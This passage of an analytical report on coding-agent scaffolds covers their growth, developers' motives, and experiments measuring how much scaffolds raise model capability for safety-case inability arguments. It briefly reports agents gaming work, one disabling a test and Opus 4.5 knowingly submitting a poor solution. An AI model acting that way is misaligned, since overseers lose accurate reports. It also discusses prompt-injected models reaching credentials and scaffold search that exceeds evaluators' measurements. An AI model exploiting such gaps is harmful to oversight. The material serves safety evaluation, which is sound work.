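An agent's size is a poor guide to its values in the other columns. OpenCode is larger than Claude Code but has fewer than half as many tools, and about three-fifths of its code, excluding tests, is for the terminal, web and desktop programs through which people use it. In April the two largest agents were also the only two with sandboxes for all three major operating systems. The authors took this for a structural pattern, but Hermes and OpenCode, which they added in July, do not fit it.

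All eleven agents run some version of the ReAct loop, and seven compact the history once it reaches a set length. Nine have hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed moments, such as before each tool call. None of the eleven standing prompts includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The developers leave that to the model's training and to any filters the provider runs. A safety argument that relies on refusals therefore can't count these prompts as a second safeguard.

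The code is also growing fast. Between April and July, Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million, and Mistral Vibe from 35,600 to 63,000. At that pace, Buhl and colleagues' one-year buffer for gains from scaffolding would have to cover several substantial changes, although much of the new code may not improve capability.

### Claude Code's exposed source

At the end of March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that lets anyone turn the compressed program back into readable code. *Inside Claude Code*, from DeepLearning.AI, puts the source at over 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Heise's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* traces those figures to a copy of the code on GitHub. Nolan (2026) rounded the total to 500,000 lines in Fortune, and Anthropic confirmed to him that it had leaked "some internal source code".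 The GitHub copy's count of slightly over 512,000 lines is the best figure available.

That code included unreleased features that Anthropic had switched off, among them a background agent and a process for tidying up memory. Some instructions on reply length applied only to Anthropic's internal version.

Liu and colleagues found that the loop itself is simple and that most of the code belongs to the systems around it:

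- **Permissions:** seven modes, from which the user chooses how much the agent may do unasked, plus the classifier, hooks and an optional sandbox. Any of these checks can block an action.
- **Context:** five methods of shortening the model's input, which Claude Code applies in turn before each call.
- **Interface:** separate displays for the terminal, code editors and other programs, all using the same loop.
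- **Storage:** session records that let a user resume, branch or rewind a conversation.

The context code is some evidence against the idea that better models make scaffolding unnecessary. Claude's context window grew from 200,000 tokens in older models to one million in the 4.6 series, but the code still had all five methods of shortening the context.

Liu and colleagues also quote a community estimate that 1.6 per cent of the code is "AI decision logic" and the rest is operational infrastructure. That would be about 8,200 of 512,000 lines. They did not do the count themselves, and the categories are too broad for a safety case. Infrastructure here includes context management, which can extend what the model does; permission checks, which restrict it; and display code, which may do neither.

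Liu and colleagues argue that separating permissions from the loop prevents a manipulated model from overriding the permission checks, because the model can act only through tool calls, which are checked by separate code. This assumes the checks have no bugs, and the user can still loosen most of them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a policy managed by the user's organisation is the only one the user cannot unset.

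### The smallest scaffolds

mini-SWE-agent, the successor to SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines, which runs the basic loop with the command line as its only tool. Each command starts in a fresh shell, so even a change of folder does not carry over to the next. There is no compaction, saved memory or subagent, and the history simply grows until the task ends or the context window is full.

Its developers kept it this small to separate what the model can do from what the scaffold contributes. Its reported scores on a standard set of software bugs are in the same range as those of scaffolds thousands of times larger, though the models and test dates differ. Someone who wants only the repaired code could do without most of a commercial scaffold. The size of Claude Code or Codex therefore does not indicate how much work an attacker would need to build a scaffold for misuse.

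These results cover fairly short tasks with a clear test of success. An unlimited history works for a repair that fits in the context window, but not for a project lasting weeks. Even mini-SWE-agent has grown a little. By July 2026 it had a time limit and a rule for stopping after repeated malformed replies.

Pi keeps its core small by moving features into extensions. Its loop is about 790 lines long, and the model gets four tools by default. Pi has no built-in sandbox because, according to its documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". But its developers supply 78 example extensions, many of which recreate features built into other scaffolds. One adds subagents in about 1,000 lines. A tester who examined only Pi's core would miss any extensions a user had installed.

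### Whether better models need less scaffolding

mini-SWE-agent suggests that the scaffold a task requires shrinks as models improve. The levelling-off that *Harness Engineering* proposes is a narrower idea, because it concerns a single fixed model. The study also defines a quantity that could test the broader claim: the smallest scaffold with which a given model reaches a given success rate on a given set of tasks. Measuring it for successive models would show whether it falls, but the study does not attempt this.

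The code offers some evidence that scaffolding is shrinking. OpenHands cut its methods of shortening the history from ten to three. In April, most of the agent prompts that mentioned git, a program for recording changes to code, told the model not to commit changes (save them to the project's history) unless asked. By July, the prompt for Codex's newest models no longer had this rule, and Mistral Vibe's prompt explained how to commit. The study suggests that models had learned the norm and that developers trusted them more. Developers may also have decided that unrequested commits do little harm, and the source code alone cannot show which explanation is right.

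Another of the study's examples is weaker than it looks. Mistral Vibe replaced its search-and-replace tool with one that requires an exact match, which the study cites as evidence that stronger models need less tolerance for error. But according to a footnote, the old tool never applied approximate matches and used them only to write more helpful error messages.

Scaffolds could keep growing even if the smallest scaffold needed for any one task shrinks, because people move on to longer jobs and want approvals, records and better displays. The smallest scaffold matters more for a safety case, because the dangerous tasks in an inability argument stay the same from one model to the next. If each new model can do those tasks with a simpler scaffold, an attacker has less to build, even if commercial scaffolds keep growing.

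### What code leaves open

Line counts don't measure capability or risk. Codex's recent growth includes a voice feature and code for connecting other programs, while in Hermes a settings change alone lets subagents start their own subagents. A reviewer who ranked changes by size would look at the voice feature before the subagent setting.

Source code is more reliable evidence of what a scaffold can enforce than tool descriptions are. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, which the model is given, an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but the study found no such check in the code. Source code does not, however, show how often users turn protections off, or how the model behaves when a protection blocks it.

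A release history gives the order of events, but it doesn't establish that each addition was a response to what came before. Guo and colleagues arrange the field in four phases, each responding to the limits of the last, but they call this a conceptual lens and note that all four approaches coexist. Some features spread because developers copied one another. Codex took most of its hook names word for word from Claude Code, and comments in Hermes's code credit OpenCode, Codex and OpenClaw. This copying weakens the study's claim that the spread of subagents across "independently developed" agents is strong evidence that their developers arrived at the same solution separately.

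The study has weaknesses. Its authors used Claude for much of the source analysis and drafting, though they say they checked the findings against the code. They corrected several errors from their April edition, including one about which language Codex's permission rules are written in. They had only the leaked March version of Claude Code, which was out of date by July. They now date every tool count and version number because they found that such details can become outdated within weeks.

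## The reasons developers give

In 2026, several developers published posts explaining why they added to their own scaffolds, which a release history cannot show. Most of them work for companies that sell scaffolds or models, and few report a controlled comparison, so it helps to check their accounts against what the companies later built. Six explanations recur in these posts.

### A rule for every failure

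In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) describes a habit of engineering a fix for every mistake an agent makes, so that the agent never repeats it. Simple fixes go into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that the scaffold adds to the model's input. Others need a program, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs selected tests. Hashimoto develops Ghostty, a terminal program, and reports that each line in its AGENTS.md is there because of a bad behaviour, and that the file stopped nearly all of these behaviours. He has no financial stake in AI companies, which makes him a more disinterested source than most.

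Six days later, OpenAI described the same practice on a larger scale in Lopopolo's *Harness Engineering* (2026), which shares its title with a separate study of eleven coding agents. A team that began with three engineers built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. When Codex failed, the engineers worked out what it lacked, then had Codex write the missing tool, check or document. Some of these checks reject code that breaks the team's rules and include repair instructions for the model in the error message. The engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave that job to scheduled agents.

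A single failure can lead to several additions to the scaffolding. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) gives the example of an agent that disables a test and a person who accepts the change by accident. Osmani would respond by adding a written rule, an automatic search for disabled tests and a new instruction for a reviewing subagent. He would remove a rule only once a better model had made it redundant.

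Failures can also lead developers to shorten an instruction file. At OpenAI, one large manual crowded out the task and went out of date, so Lopopolo's team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. The material moved, but the total may not have shrunk. Features that developers added before seeing any failure would be stronger evidence against the explanation that scaffolding grows in response to failures. Codex borrowed hook names from Claude Code, which suggests that at least some additions come from watching competitors.

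### Leaderboard scores

Public leaderboards rank agents by their scores on standard tasks. This gives companies an obvious reason to keep working on scaffolds, because a better scaffold can raise a score and changing one is much cheaper than training a new model. According to Osmani's second-hand account, LangChain took a coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, by changing only the scaffold. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the model scored 66 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with an enhanced one.

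But the pursuit of rankings explains the scaffolds in benchmark entries better than those in products. Osmani also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scores far lower on Terminal-Bench in Claude Code than in a custom scaffold. If rankings had driven Claude Code's growth, Anthropic would presumably have closed that gap. Much of a commercial scaffold, such as its displays, can't raise a benchmark score. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analyzed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, add that scaffolds built for one benchmark may not work as well on other tasks.

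### Products that keep working and remember

Two personal assistants from autumn 2026, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, show how much scaffolding a product needs to work without supervision. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch page, describes an agent that has its own cloud computer and can work around the clock. It connects to more than 4,000 apps and learns its user's preferences and standards from feedback. Users can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams. Keverenge reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) that in the US it can also make purchases once the user approves them. OpenAI plans to give each Dot an email address.

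Casey Newton, a technology journalist, tried a Dot at the launch. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), it declined a radio invitation that clashed with his calendar and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped fill in an insurance document by finding his lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents.

Meta plans to fund Muse, a free consumer assistant, by taking a cut of transactions, which gives the company a commercial reason to connect Muse to shops and payment services. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) groups Muse with Dots and OpenClaw as agents that retain context and keep working over time.

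Meta and OpenAI both want very large audiences. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, heavily promoted Muse in September as a new peer of Instagram and WhatsApp. Among individual users, Dots was first available only to those paying at least $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI extended it to the $20 plan worldwide and turned it on by default for Enterprise customers, according to the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's products have 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), but this is the potential audience for Dots, not its number of users.

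These products need a larger scaffold because a model retains nothing between calls. One of OpenAI's examples is a Dot that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill. For that, the scaffold has to run the model on a schedule, store last month's price and give the model access to the account, all of which a more capable model would still need.

The explanation would be weaker if developers cut back their memory software when they released stronger models, but OpenAI added to its memory software with GPT-6 Astra. InfoQ (2026) reported that Codex, which had relied on compaction alone, gained an experimental system that keeps notes across context windows and lets the model search earlier windows. The explanation would also be weaker if people opened accounts but never gave their agents lasting work, which even a count of accounts would not show.

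### Cheaper models

Always-on agents are expensive to run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as one reason for the limited launch of Dots (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). In November OpenAI began routing some of the agents' tasks to models that use less computing power than GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI estimates that one of its newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about one-seventh as much as Astra on the harder everyday tasks. If a router moved 70 per cent of the work (an illustrative share) from Astra to a model at that price, the bill would fall to 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 7, or 40 per cent of the original.

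Pricing can also lead developers to add subagents. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the company charges a tenth of the normal price for the part of a prompt it has already processed and stored. Each model has its own store, so a developer who switches to a cheaper model in the middle of a job loses the discount. Anthropic recommends running the cheaper model in a separate subagent instead.

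Scaffolds can also raise costs. In March 2026 Anthropic compared a single agent with a three-agent system on the same one-sentence request for a program that makes video games. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much, but its game worked, while the single agent's did not respond to the controls. OpenAI attributes the wider release of Dots to more efficient models. Gundlach and colleagues found cases where changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper, but they suspect that scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones.

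Routing matters for safety cases because it can put several models in one product. If a developer shows that the strongest model lacks a dangerous ability, the cheaper models probably lack it too. But evidence that the strongest model behaves well is a much weaker guide to how the others will behave.

### Training a model inside its scaffold

Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness", including its tools, its compaction and its repeated checking of work. Willison (2026), who quoted the remark, had not seen anyone at OpenAI acknowledge this before. Osmani describes how such training could make a scaffold grow. Developers find a useful feature, build it into the product and train the next model with it. That model uses the feature better, which gives developers a reason to keep it. Removing or altering the feature can then make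 the model perform worse, and Osmani says that changes to a tool's logic sometimes cause strange regressions.

This training is more useful when several products share a scaffold. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) reports that the Codex scaffold also underlies Dots and a product called ChatGPT Work. A model that learns to use the scaffold well could therefore improve all three.

Evidence is mixed on whether models work best in the scaffold they trained in. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, but they say they cannot tell from their data whether joint training was the reason. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 did better outside Claude Code. Osmani takes this as a sign that models become too closely fitted to their training scaffold, but a model fitted too closely to Claude Code ought to do best there. A proper test would train copies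 of one model in different scaffolds and then swap the scaffolds, which few organisations outside the labs could afford.

Joint training complicates the inability argument, which relies on a model's score in a given scaffold. A developer may change the model and scaffold at once, so the gain from a scaffold on last year's model is a poor guide to its gain on this year's. Outside testers who use only their own scaffold may miss abilities that appear in the developer's, and the Terminal-Bench result suggests that a developer's scaffold can also miss abilities that appear in an outside one.

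Gundlach and colleagues also raise a security question. If a model and scaffold depend closely on each other, a thief needs both to get their full performance. If a scaffold works well with any model, a leak like that of Claude Code's source could improve many models at once.

### What customers require

Anthropic runs a hosted service called Managed Agents, and its first design put everything for a job in one container, an isolated environment for running software. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the problems this caused. When a container failed, the session was lost. Engineers struggled to investigate faults because the containers often held customers' data. Code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials for other services, so an attacker only had to use a malicious instruction to get the model to read them. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private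 networks had to link those networks to Anthropic's or run the scaffold themselves.

Anthropic separated three components: the loop, the place where code runs, and the record of the session. It put credentials in a vault that the model's code cannot reach and made the record append-only, so new events never overwrite old ones. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic said developers' concerns include how to reconstruct what happened when several agents have worked on a job. OpenAI sells to organisations too, and *Introducing dots* describes specialist Dots for them, which also work in Microsoft's Agent 365.

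Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer could build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a data file. He thinks most of what Google and Anthropic have turned into products is the work of making such an agent secure, observable and able to recover from failures. This would help explain how a scaffold can be much larger than mini-SWE-agent without completing many more tasks.

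Speed was another reason for Anthropic's redesign, besides customer demand. The median wait for a model's first output fell by roughly 60 per cent, because sessions no longer had to start a container they might never use. Some teams also choose to require fewer approvals. Lopopolo's engineers may review Codex's changes but don't have to, on the grounds that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting for review holds up too much work. Their product was an internal beta, and a bank would probably decide differently. Still, Claude Code's users approved 93 per cent of requests, and together with the Lopopolo team's choice, this suggests that customers may value limits and records more than being asked for approval.

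### The case for smaller scaffolds

The opposing view starts from a principle that Anthropic's engineers themselves state, which is that each part of a scaffold reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. As models improve, more of those assumptions become false, and the parts built on them waste money or get in the way. *Agent Harness Design* tells developers to ask what they can stop doing.

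Anthropic has removed parts of its own scaffolds for this reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached the perceived limit of its context window. Engineers responded with context resets, which clear the window and start a fresh agent from a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, so the engineers dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, they also stopped making the agent build one feature at a time, and it still worked coherently for more than two hours.

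Taking decisions away from the scaffold can improve results. On BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, Opus 4.6 scored 45.3 per cent when every tool result went into its context and 61.6 per cent when it could write code to filter the results first. In an interview with MLOps Community, the developer Shahram Anver described building rigid tools for an agent that managed servers, instead of giving it the standard command-line program. The tools prevented mistakes at first, but about six months later, with better models, they looked like "a really dumb idea" because the scaffold was now limiting the agent.

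An unchanged scaffold can also become more useful as models improve. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 per cent on BrowseComp no matter how large a compaction budget Anthropic gave it. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 84 per cent.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extends the argument to connectors. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying that the need for people to write them had been a bottleneck. A model that can operate a computer screen can move between spreadsheets, forms and web pages without connectors. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI likewise told businesses that the model changes the need to build custom integrations. Yet later the same month OpenAI launched Dots with connections to more than 4,000 apps. It evidently still found connectors worth having, perhaps because they are faster than operating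 a screen or easier to restrict.

Anthropic's removals are also weaker evidence than they seem. Its engineers first made radical cuts to the scaffold but could not match the original's performance. They then removed one part at a time. They kept the planner, an agent that expands a short request into a full specification, because without it the system built applications with fewer features. They also kept an evaluator, which tests the finished program. On a music editor built with Opus 4.6, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. The evaluator was unnecessary for work the model could do reliably, but it still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability.

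Anthropic did not publish a controlled comparison of the scaffold before and after simplifying it. The older version built a game maker with Opus 4.5, the simplified one built a music editor with Opus 4.6, and one engineer judged the results. Anthropic concluded that the range of useful scaffolds shifts rather than shrinks as models improve. Gundlach and colleagues consider that future models might design their own tools as needed, but they expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now.

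### Whether only some parts shrink

The two views may each be right about different parts of a scaffold. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, written for the software company Red Hat, argues that capabilities move into the model while permissions, sandboxing and policy have to stay outside it. Red Hat sells this kind of infrastructure, but the reasoning does not depend on that. A better model may plan well without help, but it still won't contain a customer's purchase history, and it can't be the only thing that enforces limits on itself.

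Better models can even increase the need for enforcement. Anthropic considered protecting credentials by narrowing what each one allows, but that relies on assumptions about what Claude can't do with a limited credential. Because Claude keeps improving, the engineers instead put the credentials where Claude can't access them. They were removing context resets over the same period, which fits the proposed division well.

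Memory and connections fit it less well, because they also make models more capable. A folder for saved notes raised Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a related benchmark, from 60.4 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic also gave models a notes folder for playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town, and two of its 31 files held almost the same note about caterpillar-like creatures. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had 10 organised files, with lessons from its own failures. Connections also depend on the model. Anthropic first gave each agent a single container because earlier models could not manage several, but this became a limitation as models grew more capable.

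Permissions do not always grow, either. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's classifier can reduce the need for separate tools with their own checks.

A developer who relies on an inability argument must therefore account for memory and connections, even if it added them as product features. Both can raise *c*(*m*, *s*), and a test with an older model may understate the increase because that model may be too weak to use them well.

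## Experiments on capability with the model held fixed

Developers have described why scaffolds grow, but few of their accounts separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Experiments can measure that contribution directly by keeping the model the same, changing the scaffold and comparing the scores. In the notation of the inability argument, this comparison measures how far *c*(*m*, *s*) moves when only *s* changes, and a safety margin has to cover that movement.

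### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten percentage points on a hard mathematics test may represent more progress than ten points on a quiz, so raw gains from different benchmarks are hard to compare. This is why Davidson and three colleagues expressed gains as multiples of training compute in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They calculated this compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

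1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, this time with the addition.
3. Estimate *C*′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches *p*\* without the addition.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues based their main estimate for agent scaffolds on LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), in which the model tries several courses of action, rates each one using test results and its own reflections, and explores the most promising ones further. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 prompted with only a few worked examples. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so they judged the scaffold equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training compute. On a question-answering test, they put the equivalent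 increase at about 400-fold, but that figure comes from a line through two data points.

LATS also used about 80 times as much computing power per problem, which is a serious expense for a company with millions of users but a minor one for an attacker who needs only one success.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and could often give only a lower bound. They also warned that extra training tends to improve a model at most things, whereas a scaffold may help with only one kind of task. Because far more people can afford to write a scaffold than to train a frontier model, Davidson and colleagues were early in proposing a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of capability known to be dangerous.

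### Eighteen models on one leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues studied the question using newer data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. It covers 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Each benchmark typically has results from two scaffolds, one built for that benchmark and a general one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

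Switching from the general scaffold to the specialised one produced the largest savings, about a hundredfold at the same accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the price of running models at a fixed level of performance, which typically falls about tenfold a year. By that standard, the switch equalled roughly two years of price declines.

On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, the specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. But on GAIA, whose questions require web searches and work with files, it helped some models and harmed others. The choice of scaffold also substantially changed the ranking of models on most benchmarks, though the ranking on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, stayed much the same. Gundlach and colleagues advise anyone measuring a model's maximum ability to run it in several scaffolds and take the best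 score, which is the number an inability argument requires.

They also used a regression to test whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in scores. They converted each accuracy *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which gives more weight to changes near the top of the scale. Going from 94 to 95 per cent is nearly five times as large a step in log-odds as going from 50 to 51. They then predicted the log-odds from the logarithm of the cost and a constant for each benchmark, which together accounted for about half the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding a constant for each model improved the fit, but adding one for each scaffold instead improved it more.

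This comparison favours scaffolds. Most of them appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold's constant usually has to fit only that benchmark's results, while a model's constant has to fit its results on every benchmark. A model that is strong at programming and weak at browsing will therefore seem to explain little. Controlling for cost probably also hides some of the models' contribution, because better models tend to cost more. The data also include few scaffolds, and the general one is the baseline for nearly all the others. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this baseline and call the analysis a first pass. The analysis is good evidence that scaffolds made a large difference on this leaderboard, but weak evidence that they generally matter more than models.

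### Three models in three scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, defend the general claim only for long tasks and models of similar ability. Their most striking figures come from the same leaderboard and cover a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in SWE-agent and 34 per cent in the general scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46 per cent in SWE-agent and 12 per cent in the general scaffold, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the general one.

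All three falls involve the same general scaffold, which may suit this benchmark badly. They show how much a tester could miss by using that scaffold alone, but not how far a better one could lift Sonnet 4.5 above 68 per cent, which is what the scaffold premise is about. In another of the paper's examples, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the harder SWE-bench Pro rose from 45.9 to 55.4 per cent, according to a leaderboard run by Morph, a vendor.

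Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They gave every combination of three models and three scaffolds two attempts at each task, with the same limit of 50 steps. The minimal scaffold had no context compression, retries or checks. The improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

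| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models. That ratio depends heavily on the study's design, because they picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and included a scaffold without basic features. They do not claim that it holds elsewhere. They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

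The last upgrade, from the improved scaffold to the full one, matters more for a safety margin. It added 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. Someone who measured the gain on Kimi and assumed the same for GLM would have underestimated it by a factor of six.

### Whether the differences are shrinking

If better models depended less on their scaffolds, a developer could make a smaller allowance for scaffolding with each generation. The best evidence that they do comes from results on the full SWE-bench Verified that Guo and colleagues compiled in June 2026. The results include scores for three successive Claude models in both the minimal mini-SWE-agent and Anthropic's own scaffold. The gap between the two scaffolds was 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100 per cent, but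 the gap also falls by almost half in log-odds, which allow for that.

However, the settings differed. Opus 4.5 reached 76.8 per cent in mini-SWE-agent with extended thinking, which lets a model reason longer before it answers. With medium reasoning it scored 74.4 per cent, which would widen the gap to Anthropic's figure to 6.5 points.

Guo and colleagues highlight a different, less reliable comparison, in which scores vary across scaffolds by 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 4.4 for Opus. But the Opus range mixes two models. Its lowest score, 73.2 per cent in a version of SWE-agent, belongs to Opus 4, and the others belong to Opus 4.5. Opus 4 scored 67.6 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, so its range was at least 5.6 points. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet range also mixes versions. Its lowest score dates from June 2024, before the October version that other entries used. Without that score the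 range is 4.6 points, about the same as the 4.4 reported for Opus.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows no such convergence. Guo and colleagues analysed the 20 models on its official leaderboard that had results in at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points, and for 14 of the 20 models it was at least 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 59.4 per cent in Google's Gemini CLI to 80.2 per cent in TongAgents. These are recent models. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 differed by even more between two scaffolds.

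A range like this widens as more teams submit entries, and the entries can also differ in settings and budgets. Better models still made a large difference on the same leaderboard, where Codex's score rose from 49.6 per cent with GPT-5 to 82.2 per cent with GPT-5.5.

Some of the gains also came from using more tokens or finishing sooner. The best listed scaffold for Claude Opus 4.6 used a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt, against 79,400 for Terminus 2, a simpler open-source scaffold. It ran out of time on 7.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 18.2 per cent for Terminus 2. An attacker with no deadline might get part of that improvement by letting the simpler scaffold run longer.

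### METR's scaffolds and the commercial ones

A safety tester may worry that heavily engineered commercial coding agents will bring out abilities that the tester's own scaffold misses. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, checked this for its measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold. Before every action in Triframe, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals, and only the highest-rated action runs.

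Neither commercial scaffold was clearly better than the one METR compared it with. METR resampled its results many times to see how easily chance could change the order. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, practically a tie, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5 per cent. METR had worried that Claude Code needed more than its initial budget of 8 million tokens, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the result.

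Judging from the transcripts, one reason may be that coding agents usually work with a person who checks in, but METR's tasks have nobody to do so. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

This is reassuring about METR's choice of scaffolds, but a meaningful difference is still possible. METR used the general GPT-5 model rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit the Codex scaffold better, and the author doubted only that switching models would more than double the time horizon. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so a scaffold that doubled it would be equivalent to more than four months of progress.

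Scaffolds can still perform differently despite this result. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared the commercial scaffolds with the better of its own two for each model. The Terminal-Bench scores are compatible with this. Claude Code was the weakest scaffold listed for Opus 4.6 on that benchmark, and the strongest came from teams working on it. METR's comparison does not measure what similar effort would achieve on METR's tasks.

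### Scaffolds written by a model

Such effort used to require engineers. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, hand the work to a coding agent. Their system searches for the scaffold *s* that gives the highest average score for a fixed model *m*:

1. Software runs a few existing scaffolds on a set of tasks. It saves their code, their scores and a full log of every attempt.
2. A coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) searches these files for the causes of failures.
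3. The agent writes new scaffolds, each a single Python program.
4. Software checks that the new programs run, tests them on the tasks and saves the results with the others.
5. The cycle repeats. At the end, the system returns the scaffolds with the best combinations of accuracy and context used.

A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. On a text-classification problem, the best scaffold reached 56.7 per cent when the agent could read the full logs, and 41.3 per cent when it received only code and scores. Adding summaries to the code and scores did not help. The need for full logs is no real obstacle to an attacker, because anyone who runs a scaffold can keep its logs.

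With Opus 4.6, the scaffold found by Meta-Harness scored 76.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 58.0 per cent for Claude Code. Only 1.7 points of that 18-point difference came from the search, which started from two existing scaffolds, the better of which already scored 74.7 per cent. The search also used the same 89 tasks as the final test. Lee, Nair and colleagues checked the winning scaffold for task-specific text, which would reveal memorised answers, but that check cannot rule out subtler overfitting or the possibility that the best of many candidates scored well by luck. Their mathematics experiment is more reliable because it tested the result on new problems. The system used one set of problems to find a way of retrieving solved examples, and the same method raised scores on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models.

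Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, began with much less, a scaffold whose only tool was a command line. Each round of their method works as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 attempts every task at least twice in the current scaffold.
2. From the second round on, software compares the results with the predictions that came with the last edits, and reverses edits that did not work.
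3. A debugging agent reads the logs and reports why each task succeeded or failed.
4. An editing agent uses the reports to change the scaffold. For every edit it names the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break.

The agent that edits the scaffold cannot alter the tests, swap the model or raise its reasoning budget. The search started from a command-line scaffold that scored 69.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score had risen to 77.0 per cent. In the same comparison, Codex scored 71.9 per cent and OpenCode scored 47.2 per cent.

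The editing agent was much better at predicting improvements than damage. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix did get fixed, five times the rate for random guesses. But it foresaw only 11 per cent of the tasks that an edit broke. A developer should not rely on such an agent to predict what a change to a scaffold will break.

### What each part contributed

In the experiment that *Harness Engineering* cites, Lin and colleagues then tested each evolved part by putting it into the original command-line scaffold and leaving everything else unchanged.

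| Scaffold | All 89 tasks | Change from original | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | – | 51.7% |
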